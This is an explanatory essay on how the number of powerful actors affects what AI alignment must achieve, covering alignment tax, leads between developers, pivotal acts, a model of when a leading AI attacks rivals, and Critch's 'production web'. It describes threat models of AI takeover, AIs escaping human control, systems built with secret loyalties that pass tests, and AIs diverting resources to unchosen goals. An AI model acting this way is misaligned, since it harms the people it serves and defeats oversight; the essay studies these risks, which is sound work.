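# How the number of powerful actors changes what AI alignment must achieve, and how competitive aligned AI must be

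## Aligned AI, unaligned AI, and one or many powerful actors

AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that try to do what the people responsible for them want. It may require extra money and time, or leave the developer with a less capable system. How much of this a developer can accept depends on who else has powerful AI. A developer with no serious rival can get by with a slow and expensive system, but one with fifty rivals may lose its position to them if it does the same.

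Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, can each build an AI that does most office work. Birch builds the cheapest system it can and spends $100 million a year on it. Alder does more testing and human supervision to be sure that its system serves Alder's goals, so the same amount of work costs it $125 million. Birch's system does its tasks well but puts some of its effort and earnings towards goals that nobody at Birch chose.

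If Birch did not exist, or was years behind, Alder could pay the extra $25 million and carry on. If Birch is level with Alder, it can undercut Alder's prices, take its customers and use the proceeds to buy more computers. A growing share of the economy then passes through Birch's system, which skims some of it off. Alder could try to make a deal with Birch, but a deal would be much harder with fifty competitors like Birch in a dozen countries. The size of the extra cost also matters. Alder could probably absorb $1 million whatever the competition, but $900 million only if nobody was close behind.

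### What "aligned" means, and aligned with whom

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose an AI buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges. Christiano still counts that AI as aligned, because his definition depends on motive and the AI was trying to please the operator. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned AI could even build an unaligned one by accident.

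Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise. Nobody has a good account of what it means for a machine to "try" to do something, and a machine is not necessarily trying to achieve the objective its developer trained it on. Evolution optimized humans for reproduction, yet it would be wrong to describe people as trying to maximize their number of descendants. He thinks it is even harder to define what an operator "wants".

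When AIs compete, it also matters who controls the resources they gain. In Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano calls a system safe when it applies its efforts as its users would want, and in particular when the users keep effective control over most of the resources and influence it gains. Good motives and user control usually go together, but a well-meaning AI may lose its owner's savings to a swindler, and a hostile AI may earn its owner a good deal if it is guarded closely enough. Aligned AI in the full sense tries to do what its users or overseers want, and what it gains stays under their control as a result. Unaligned AI spends at least part of its effort on ends its users would not endorse.

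The qualifier "at least part" is needed because an unaligned AI can be a useful worker most of the time. Christiano said on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) that comparing such a system to a bad employee is not far off. His concern is that there could be many of them. If machines do nearly all the important thinking, it is as if every human had ten bad employees, and society may find it hard to keep stopping them from getting what they want.

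An aligned AI is not necessarily good for everybody. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of society and takes into account everyone it affects. In the paper's example of a direct alignment failure, Ted wants a hiring algorithm free of racial bias and removes race from the data, but the system infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. In its example of a social alignment failure, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. The system does what Mark wants but also increases political polarization, and he carries on regardless.

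Christiano's definition and the one used for Alder are both of the direct kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws the same line in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, using harsher cases. If a dictator gives an AI general control of his army, Carlsmith counts the AI as rogue if it refuses to give the army back, but not if it invades a neighbour as the dictator intended. Even if every AI is aligned, there may therefore still be wars of conquest, or fifty companies whose perfectly obedient systems work against one another. Korinek and Balwit trace most failures of social alignment to such conflicts between individual and group goals. They look to law, norms and markets for the remedy, because better engineering will not settle whose goals should win.

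### Unipolar, multipolar, singleton

The terms "unipolar", "bipolar" and "multipolar" come from the study of international relations, where they describe a world with one, two, or more than two centres of power, according to the entry on polarity at the EA Forum (2021), a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The Cold War is the standard example of a bipolar world, and many scholars describe the 1990s, when the United States was the only superpower, as unipolar. Writers on AI tend to drop "bipolar" and often use "multipolar" for any world with more than one centre of power. The EA Forum entry links this usage to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

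The word "unipolar" also has a stronger meaning in writing about AI than in political science. The political scientist William Wohlforth calls a system unipolar when nobody can form a counterbalance to the leading state. A state can lead such a system without controlling the behaviour of all other countries, as the United States did in the 1990s. Writers on AI usually mean something closer to rule. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, calls an outcome unipolar when one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all opponents, and uses it to control the course of the future. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, describes a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world.

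An actor that nobody could stop but that has not taken over anything falls between those two descriptions. Wohlforth's test handles this case better, because how much a developer can devote to alignment depends on whether anyone can challenge it, regardless of what it does with its power. So a unipolar scenario is a future in which one actor, human or AI, holds enough power that no other can check it. A multipolar scenario is one in which several actors hold powerful AI and none can dictate to the others. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats the terms as the ends of a wide spectrum, which seems right. A company one year ahead of five others is nearer the unipolar end than a company one week ahead, and it may move back toward the multipolar end if its lead shrinks.

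Humans may not hold the power in a multipolar world. Carlsmith uses "loss of control" for the disaster that alignment should prevent, in which AIs acting against human intentions become the dominant actors. He stresses that this requires neither a single AI nor a coordinated plan. Many AIs with different aims could escape human control separately and together hold all the power, even while they fight and trade with each other. Humans likewise came to dominate other animals without any group coordinating it.

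Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. People often use the term as though it meant one all-powerful AI, but a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could also be a singleton. A superintelligent machine (one far better than people at almost any mental task) would be one if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans.

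Bostrom's oddest example of a singleton has no ruler. It starts with a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people accept the code and can monitor and punish breaches, holdouts have a selfish reason to join. If the code then spreads everywhere and is detailed enough to steer the whole world's behaviour, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. He says one could also arise if all advanced cultures came to share the same values. A singleton can contain any number of people with clashing aims, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

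"Unipolar" and "singleton" therefore mean different things. The world ruled by a dictator with an unbeatable AI army is both. The world under Bostrom's moral code is a singleton, but no member is far more powerful than the others. Either arrangement can reduce the need for aligned AI to compete with unaligned AI. The dictator has no competitors left, and under the code, members can punish anyone who uses unaligned AI to get ahead.

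### Developers, systems and centres of power

Writers who ask whether the future holds one powerful AI or many sometimes count different things. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, count superintelligences, calling a world with one unipolar and a world with several multipolar. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts nations. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* counts developers, sorting its scenarios by whether a single dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. These counts can differ widely in the same world. Whether a scenario is unipolar or multipolar depends on the number of centres of power, meaning actors that can set their own course without another actor simply overruling them.

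| Case | Developers | AI systems | Centres of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, with no rival, runs a million copies of a model | One | One or a million, depending on how far the copies act together | One if the copies obey the company or share a goal; otherwise perhaps many |
| Two states have an enforceable treaty on AI | Two or more | Many | Two, unless an enforcing body can overrule both |
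| Many firms rent the same model | One | One model in many running copies | Many, or one if the developer can dictate terms to its customers |

The million-copy company is possible because AIs can be copied. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AIs able to copy themselves could become far more numerous than people as well as more powerful. But a large number of AIs does not by itself spread power among many actors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning from Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that a single person could have access to millions of superintelligent systems, all helping that person to seize power. Carlsmith thinks it is not always clear whether copies of a model are one AI or many, and that for questions of coordination it mostly matters how easily they can coordinate and whether they have roughly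 similar goals. If the copies are unaligned and work together, the centre of power may be the copies and not the company. And if a comparable company exists, the scenario is not unipolar, however many copies each company runs.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask what would happen if each new superintelligence had a ten percent chance of being aligned with humanity. If only one survived, it would have a ten percent chance of being aligned. In a large population, about a tenth would be aligned and could act as humanity's advocates. This argument works if each superintelligence's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. A million copies of one model should probably be counted as something much closer to one superintelligence, because they may all be misaligned together.

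Whether the treaty leaves one centre of power or two depends on who enforces it. If each state inspects the other's data centres and threatens to retaliate against cheating, there are still two, because either state can walk out. If they instead create a joint agency that neither can resist, there may be only one. Even that might not be a singleton, because Bostrom's definition requires control over matters such as taxation and territory, which a treaty on AI could leave alone. The EA Forum has a looser test, under which humanity forms a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. Two states could pass that test on AI and fail it on nearly everything else. Cooperation on AI is what matters for the cost of alignment. As long as the treaty holds, neither state gains by switching to cheaper unaligned systems, and both can accept expensive aligned ones. A third state with good AI outside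 the treaty would bring back the pressure to switch.

The renting firms may be the most competitive of the three cases within their own markets, but they all pay for the same model, so any amount that alignment adds to its price puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others. They have an incentive to use unaligned AI only when a different developer offers something cheaper or better. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls an AI, and note that in principle these could be separate parties, as they are here, which makes alignment more complicated. If the developer can change the model's behaviour or cut off a customer at will, and customers have no alternative, then one developer could hold power over a market of a thousand firms. It does not hold that power if customers can easily switch or governments can overrule it.

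### The price of alignment

Alder's extra $25 million a year is an alignment tax, meaning the extra money or time a developer spends, or the performance it gives up, to make an AI aligned. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI.

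The efficiency gap measures the same burden in terms of output, as how much less an aligned system achieves per unit of cost than the most efficient unaligned one. If Birch's system is the most efficient there is, a dollar buys Alder 80 percent of the work it buys Birch, so a tax of 25 percent corresponds to a gap of 20 percent. An aligned system that cost $1 billion for the same work would have a gap of 90 percent.

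Aligned AI is competitive when it is about as cheap and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano requires alignment methods to be competitive, secure and scalable. Alder's system is not competitive at $125 million but would be at $101 million.

Birch could prefer its unaligned system without being reckless. Suppose the system diverts 5 percent of everything it produces. Birch still keeps 95 units of work for each $100 million, compared with Alder's 80. A manager who looked only at Birch's own returns would choose the unaligned system, even knowing about the diversion. If every company reasons this way, 5 percent of the economy's output goes to ends that no human chose.

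Carlsmith thinks aligned AI needs only "adequately competitive safety", an alignment tax low enough, given the competitors who actually exist, that no loss of control results. He doubts that it needs "fully competitive safety", which would mean matching the most incautious rival imaginable and would require an extremely low tax. The acceptable tax therefore depends on the competitors. Alder's 25 percent tax might pass easily if Birch is five years behind, but fail if Birch is close behind.

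## What aligned AI must do when one project is far ahead

Suppose Alder builds AI that outperforms people at almost everything before Birch has anything comparable. The most efficient system would make Alder the world's dominant power within one week. Alder instead uses an aligned system that is ten times less efficient, so it needs ten weeks. Christiano gives these figures in a postscript to his Arbital essay and argues that the delay is a problem only if the competition is close behind. If Birch would also need one week with an unaligned system, Alder still finishes first as long as Birch is more than nine weeks behind. Alder can therefore tolerate a 90 percent efficiency gap that would probably ruin it in a crowded market.

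The postscript considers an extreme case where AI goes from something few people care about to far beyond human ability in days or weeks, while the rest of the world changes at its usual pace. Christiano does not think this is likely. He writes that anyone who does should care more about raising aligned AI from 0.001 percent of the best possible efficiency to 10 percent, because 10 percent may be enough.

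A large lead can also help if AI develops slowly. Christiano considers a single safety-conscious project that stays far enough ahead to use inefficient aligned AI, either forever or until someone works out how to make aligned AI efficient. The second option is easier for Alder, because it has to stay ahead only for as long as the research takes and can then offer Birch an aligned system that is efficient enough to use. Christiano is somewhat skeptical that an early AI project could take over the world, or that anyone should want it to.

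### Pivotal acts

A leading project might also use its AI for one job and then stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "pivotal act" for a limited task that stops others from building dangerous AI. His usual example is an AI that destroys the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI models. He uses this example to show how much power such a task requires, and does not propose doing it.

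An AI built for a pivotal act can be uncompetitive in nearly every ordinary way. It could be useless at office work and cost a thousand times as much to run as Birch's system. But it has to complete the act before Birch builds something dangerous, even if the owners of the chips resist. The effect also has to last, because if the act sets Birch back by only a month, Alder will face the same problem again a month later.

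The system must also do the job without terrible side effects, and stop afterwards. This is difficult because an AI powerful enough to stop every other developer, for example by shutting down data centres across the world, could probably also do a lot of harm. Yudkowsky doubts that any task is both modest enough to be safe and powerful enough to matter. Destroying another country's data centres would also look to that country like an act of war.

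In an informal review, Charbel-Raphael puts his hopes in the plan of a researcher known as Davidad, who has $74 million over four years from the British research agency ARIA. Charbel-Raphael thinks it is the only plan that could produce an AI capable of a true pivotal act, and he likes that it could proceed somewhat democratically, but he thinks it will probably come too late.

### One system, and whoever commands it

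When one project is far ahead, its AI can be slow, but a serious flaw in it is harder to survive. If one of fifty companies loses control of its AI, the other forty-nine can help contain it, whereas nobody can contain the only powerful AI in the world. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that a single dominant AI would need perfect alignment on the first attempt. That seems too strong while the project can still switch its system off, find out what went wrong and try again. Once the system controls things that the project cannot take back, there may be no second attempt, so the project should use its lead for testing before then.

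Even a flawless AI system may serve the wrong people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examined how AI could enable coups. People who seize power normally need many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who can refuse. Advanced AI could remove that need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others use, such as military robots that pass every test and later turn on the government. Or a small group could keep the best AI for weapons design, hacking and strategy to itself.

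Direct alignment would not prevent any of these coups. A large lead makes them easier, since nobody outside the leading project has AI good enough to detect or resist them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against such misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the best systems for several parties. Alder could give a legislature and a court access without giving Birch any, so this sharing need not shrink Alder's lead.

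Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks very few systems could end up in this position. In an interview quoted in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of up to three of its smartest AIs, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything. He adds that nobody can currently choose what those minds value, because nobody has solved alignment.

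### When a lead is long enough to dominate

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set out a model of when the first powerful AI will end up dominating, in a draft that they circulated for comments. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call it the Lag-Attack-Defense model. It contains two AIs, and the first attacks the second as soon as it can. An "attack" is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence ready. The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

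- Takeoff time runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time is how much later the second AI starts its takeoff.
- Attack time is how long the first AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long the second AI needs to plan and set up a defence.

Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, the attack comes after takeoff time plus attack time. The defence is ready after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time appears in both sums and the model assumes that it is the same for both AIs, so it cancels. The first AI dominates if

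attack time < lag time + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, the second AI is 15 days behind, and a defence takes 3 days. The defence is ready 12 days before the attack, and neither AI dominates. If the attack takes only 6 days and the second AI is 60 days behind, the attack comes 57 days before the defence would be ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also allow for uncertainty by treating each time as a normal distribution, and give these two cases:

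| Lag time: mean (standard deviation) | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that one AI dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | almost 100% |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.3% |

In the second row, lag plus defence minus attack averages −12, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 9), or about 4.4. The first AI wins only if this number is positive, which is a little under three standard deviations above the average, so its chance is about 0.3 percent. That figure assumes the lag is known to within a few days, and nobody knows it that precisely. If the standard deviation of the lag is 15 instead of 3, the chance rises to about 22 percent.

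The first AI also wins whenever either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. In another of the draft's examples, someone who expects lags of months, and attacks and defences of days, might therefore put the chance of a unipolar outcome at 92 percent or more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that the lag and the defence time are both fairly likely to be longer than the attack time.

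### Testing the model

The assumption of equal takeoff times has to go if one project is paying for alignment and the other is not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that an alignment tax could give each AI its own takeoff, attack and defence times, but they keep the simpler version. In the fuller version, Alder dominates if

Alder's takeoff + Alder's attack < lag + Birch's takeoff + Birch's defence.

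If Birch is 20 weeks behind, with a takeoff of 10 weeks and a defence time of 3 weeks, the right-hand side is 33 weeks. Alder needs 6 weeks for an attack, so its own takeoff can last almost 27 weeks, or 2.7 times as long as Birch's. If Birch is only 7 weeks behind, Alder's takeoff can last almost 14 weeks. Takeoff time no longer cancels, and the length of Alder's lead determines how much extra time it can spend on being careful.

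The simple model also assumes that the leader attacks, but the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 to disarm the Soviet Union. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's later models let the leader choose whether to attack. If it values a successful attack at 100, leaving its rival alone at 40 and a failed attack at 10, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of success is above one in three. If failure were no worse than leaving the rival alone, any chance of success would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. That may be true of an unaligned AI that wants power, but an aligned AI would attack only if its overseers wanted it to.

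More AIs make domination harder, because an attacker has to beat all of them. If it has an 80 percent chance of beating each of ten rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all ten is about 11 percent. An AI that is unsure whether it is in the lead also has more reason to defend itself, because an attack would destroy it if it were undefended.

A harder assumption to defend is that an attack always works against an AI without a finished defence and never works against one with it. A much smarter attacker might break through even a finished defence. In Bostrom's example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it mostly drives its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead is superintelligent in month 12, while its rival reaches the nine-month mark only in month 15. If everything took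 ten times as long, the same lead would leave the two projects almost level. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that takeoff may matter after all if success depends on relative capability.

It is also unclear whether attack will be quicker than defence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI often favours the attacker, partly because critical infrastructure can run for years on software with known flaws. The attacker needs only one hole that the defender missed. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) reaches a less certain conclusion. In its model, the chance of a breach is quite sensitive to the relative speed of the two sides, but it is hard to say which side AI will speed up more. AI may not speed up some parts of an attack much, because computers already scan networks automatically and a phishing attack has to wait for a person to fall for it. Defenders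 can also slow attacks down on purpose, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions.

Finally, the model rules out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this by citing the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that rational parties may fight if they can gain by lying about their strength or if they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. The laggard gains little by making concessions if the leader can still attack it afterwards. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between AIs and humans, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that AIs built to tell the truth and keep their promises would be different. Aligned AIs might well do both if their owners wanted a deal.

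### A lead as a budget

Alder can use its lead without attacking anyone, by working more carefully than it could if Birch were level. Suppose some stage of development takes time T at full speed and k times as long if Alder does it safely. The extra time is (k − 1) × T. Alder stays in front only if this is no more than its lead, L:

(k − 1) × T ≤ L, or k ≤ 1 + L/T.

If the work takes 26 weeks at full speed, a seven-week lead allows k to be at most about 1.27. Alder's alignment tax of 25 percent, if taken as extra time instead of money, would use up six and a half of the seven weeks. If the same work took only one week at full speed, a seven-week lead would allow k to be 8. The scenario in Christiano's postscript leaves room for so much inefficiency because its race is so short.

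The seven-week figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models into one score. According to Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

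Open-weight and Chinese models are further behind. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) find that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. This is slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

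| Lead | What it measures | Largest k for 26 weeks of work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | Median time a model stays top of the index | 1.27 |
| 4 months | Average lag of open-weight models | 1.67 |
| 7 months | Average lag of Chinese models | 2.17 |
| 1 year | GPT-4's time at the top | 3 |

The row that applies depends on who the leader is worried about. An American company that feared only Chinese competitors could take a little over twice as long as it would at full speed, but it would have almost no slack if it feared its nearest American competitor. The open-weight figure is a sort of deadline, because once an open model catches up, the leader's rivals include anyone who can afford to run it.

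These figures cover public releases, so the real leads may be quite different. If Alder keeps its best model private for six months, the index won't include it, and Birch may be withholding a model too. A model also loses the top spot when its own developer releases a better one, so seven weeks may understate how long a company leads. Rankings also depend on the choice of tests. In September 2026, the Artificial Analysis (2026) index ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, but an index with different tests could reverse them. Test scores also don't show which company has the most computing power, or which could stop the others.

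A developer may also not want to use up its lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that weigh the harm from an unaligned superintelligence against what they could expect from a race. Depending on that harm and the capability gap between the states, pausing may be rational for both, or a race may be the only stable outcome.

### What leads of different sizes allow

In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, among the people behind it. The delay is called Plan A, and Timewell lists four alternatives. In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's progress. In Plan C, the leader uses some of its lead to work on safety. Plan D is to race at full speed,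 and Plan S is to halt indefinitely.

Plan A gets its time from an agreement, so no project needs to be ahead. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the plan calls for several companies in several countries to reach similar levels, so that no project gains an overwhelming lead. Plan C instead relies on a project's lead over its rivals, which provides a limited amount of time. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft guide to Plan C, written for a responsible company whose rivals are one to twelve months behind.

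The company keeps improving its AI until the AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. It then stops raising general capabilities and uses most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy before letting it manage further development. The company pauses this late because stronger AI can do more of the safety research during the pause. This is a gamble, because the company has to control increasingly dangerous systems on the way there. With a larger lead, it could also pause earlier and still have enough time for the later pause.

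The roadmap also recommends that the company keep part of its lead in reserve, because the AIs that take over the work will need time to build their own successors carefully. If Alder holds back two weeks of its seven-week lead, the largest k for 26 weeks of work falls from 1.27 to 1.19. Even with a lead of a few months and such precautions, the roadmap says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C.

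What happens after the pause depends on how much of a competitive disadvantage alignment still is. If the disadvantage has become small, the leader can give its alignment methods to competitors, who will probably use them. If it remains large, competitors who are racing hard will refuse them. The leader then has to stay ahead of these competitors, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. If it does none of these, aligned AI will still have to compete, only later.

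Under Plan D, there may be hardly any budget for safety. *Ten people on the inside* considers a careless company where about ten employees work on preventing misalignment with minimal resources. These employees can't make the company wait ten weeks instead of one, but the essay argues that they could still reduce the risk substantially if they were thoughtful, and that people outside should prepare research for them to use.

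### How long future leads will be

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues that preceded *AI 2040*, puts the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. That is longer than the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, but close to the gaps for open-weight and Chinese models. The leader in the scenario focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. A lead could grow this way, because the company with the best AI also has the best help in building the next one.

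In *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, Whitfill doubts that a project's lead has to grow. He imagines OpenAI using GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying for the earlier steps. He supposes that people who expect a lasting lead think OpenAI could ban GPT-8 from helping competitors. OpenAI could refuse to sell GPT-8 to anyone, but it would lose the income. Millidge also expects several powerful AIs, arguing that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is hard to scale, and the gaps between competitors are narrow.

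Kokotajlo himself thinks that a lead could vanish overnight. When 80,000 Hours asked him whether China could steal a frontier model from an American company, he called it "quite plausible". If Birch stole Alder's model, it would have everything Alder had spent years developing, and Alder would lose its seven-week lead before using it. Theft can also make it easier for the leader to be cautious. The roadmap points out that if China advances mainly by copying American models, American companies lose almost nothing by slowing down, because China slows down with them.

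## What aligned AI must do when many actors have powerful AI

Once Birch and other companies and governments have caught up with Alder, nobody can rely on a lead any more. Suppose alignment research has gone well and each of these actors has an AI that does what its owner wants. Some researchers think the owners could then settle their remaining problems with their AIs' help, while others expect the owners to push each other into an outcome that none of them wanted.

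### One or many humans, one or many AIs

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) treats the use of AI as delegation and sorts it by how many humans delegate and how many AI systems they delegate to. A company or government counts as one human if it is united enough for an AI to treat it as one.

The simplest case is one human and one AI. Critch and Krueger compare it to a chief executive, Alice, who gives work to an employee, Bob. Alice needs to understand what Bob can do and explain what she wants from him. She also needs some control, such as the power to cancel his building access if he behaves erratically. This is the ordinary alignment problem, and Alder would face it even without competitors.

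When one human uses many AIs, the AIs can produce bad results together even if each works well. Suppose Alder uses separate AIs for purchasing, production and delivery. Each may do its job properly while together they waste energy or cause pollution that Alder didn't want. Critch and Krueger also worry about AIs that cooperate too well, since a group of them might be able to bargain with governments or powerful corporations. Alder therefore has to predict what the whole group will do and decide how much freedom each AI should have.

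With many humans and one AI, it is no longer clear whose wishes the AI should follow. Alder's founders might agree to build a powerful system and then disagree about how to use it, perhaps because they never expected to succeed. Outsiders, including the government, will also want some control. An AI that tries to do what its operator wants is not much help when it has five operators who want different things. The operators need a way to reach decisions they will all accept.

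The last case is many humans and many AIs. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and share prices suddenly collapsed. Each firm had delegated trading to its own software, but nobody had designed how the algorithms would work together. Critch and Krueger expect such effects to be larger and harder to predict if AI lets algorithms do more. They ask readers to imagine that, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

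Critch and Krueger argue that the simplest case, one human with one AI, will not last long. A developer with a powerful AI can make money by selling copies, and competitors who see what it can do will try to build their own. Research that succeeds in the simplest case would help people study the harder ones, but it would make the world less safe if it gave companies the confidence to release millions of AIs before anybody knows how they will interact.

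Critch and Krueger conclude that it is wise to prepare for the many-to-many case in advance, though they do not predict that it will end badly. Governments agreed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But armies entered the First World War with machine guns and without tactics to suit them. The ozone example is not very reassuring for AI, because the lead in AI can change hands within weeks.

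### The production web

In March 2021, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories of human extinction without a single culprit. The main one runs as follows:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning. Competing firms build it into management software, and managers find that the software can do almost all of their work, including resolving conflicts between staff.
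2. Companies that keep making decisions the old way fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin trading with each other. Together with manufacturers that can build almost anything with robots, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of them replace all their human workers and give them generous payoffs.
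4. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. It is also hard to take the companies to court, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers and the companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices.
5. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.
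6. The companies no longer have any reason to please people. They gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

Critch then changes the details, but humans lose control in every version. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, but countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose business to countries with looser ones. In the fastest version, automated trading organisations give away houses, cars and yachts to keep the public on their side, then start covering the Earth with factories early in their second year.

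The versions share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because somebody has to lead, but it hardly matters who. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, says that roles explain the outcome of such a process better than particular agents do. On this view, someone trying to understand a market failure should look more at whether there are monopolies or unions than at what one firm might do.

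In the production web, the process is the competitive pressure to produce. If Alder's board refuses to automate, Birch takes its customers and the world soon returns to the same course. So aligning or shutting down one company's AI may achieve little. Critch suggests that doing so could even be harder than changing the whole system, just as persuading one member to leave a group is sometimes harder than persuading the whole group to skip the restaurant.

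In another of Critch's stories, two countries each use AI to watch the other's weapons, and threaten total retaliation against any attack. One country's system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. This happens whether the system retaliates automatically or human officers have orders to act on its warnings. More reliable detectors would make the war less likely, and so would ending the policy of answering threats with threats. Critch wants both kinds of remedy for the production web too. He thinks developers should build AIs with a strong preference against human extinction, and societies should reduce competitive pressure to a level that people can live with.

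### Are these AIs simply misaligned?

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied to Critch that his stories describe a familiar problem. The management software and the trading organisations do not pursue their owners' goals, so alignment between one human and one AI has already failed. Critch's own text supports her, because it describes the companies' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters left over from training the software to run businesses productively.

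Kosoy grants two reasons why a world with many actors might need extra technical work. Several AIs, each aligned with a different user, could interact in ways that leave all the users worse off than they need to be, and better design might prevent this. Aligned AI might also have to compete with unaligned AI already deployed, in which case making it safe must not make it less capable. She suspects that nobody can fully meet this requirement, and that aligned AIs will need a significant head start over all unaligned ones. If she is right, aligned AI needs a lead even in a multipolar world, though many actors with aligned AI could share it. She adds that an AI with several users needs a way to balance their goals, which is Critch and Krueger's case of many humans and one AI.

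Another commenter gave an example of the wasteful interaction. Two AIs each give 90 percent of their weight to human values and 10 percent to controlling resources, and both have learned in training to settle into an equilibrium, a state in which neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If the only equilibrium is a ruthless fight over resources, these two nearly aligned AIs could make the Earth uninhabitable. The commenter doubted that very capable AIs would behave like this. An AI that chose its strategy by predicting what its overseers would approve of would not choose such a fight, and AIs that are bad at bargaining would probably be bad at gaining resources too.

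Christiano sided with Kosoy. He agreed with Critch that competition would make companies produce and invest a great deal, but he asked what would happen to the proceeds. He argued that an aligned company could automate, trade with the other companies in the web and produce as efficiently as any of them, then spend its earnings as its shareholders wished. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories. Before that, the AI would explain to the board where things were heading.

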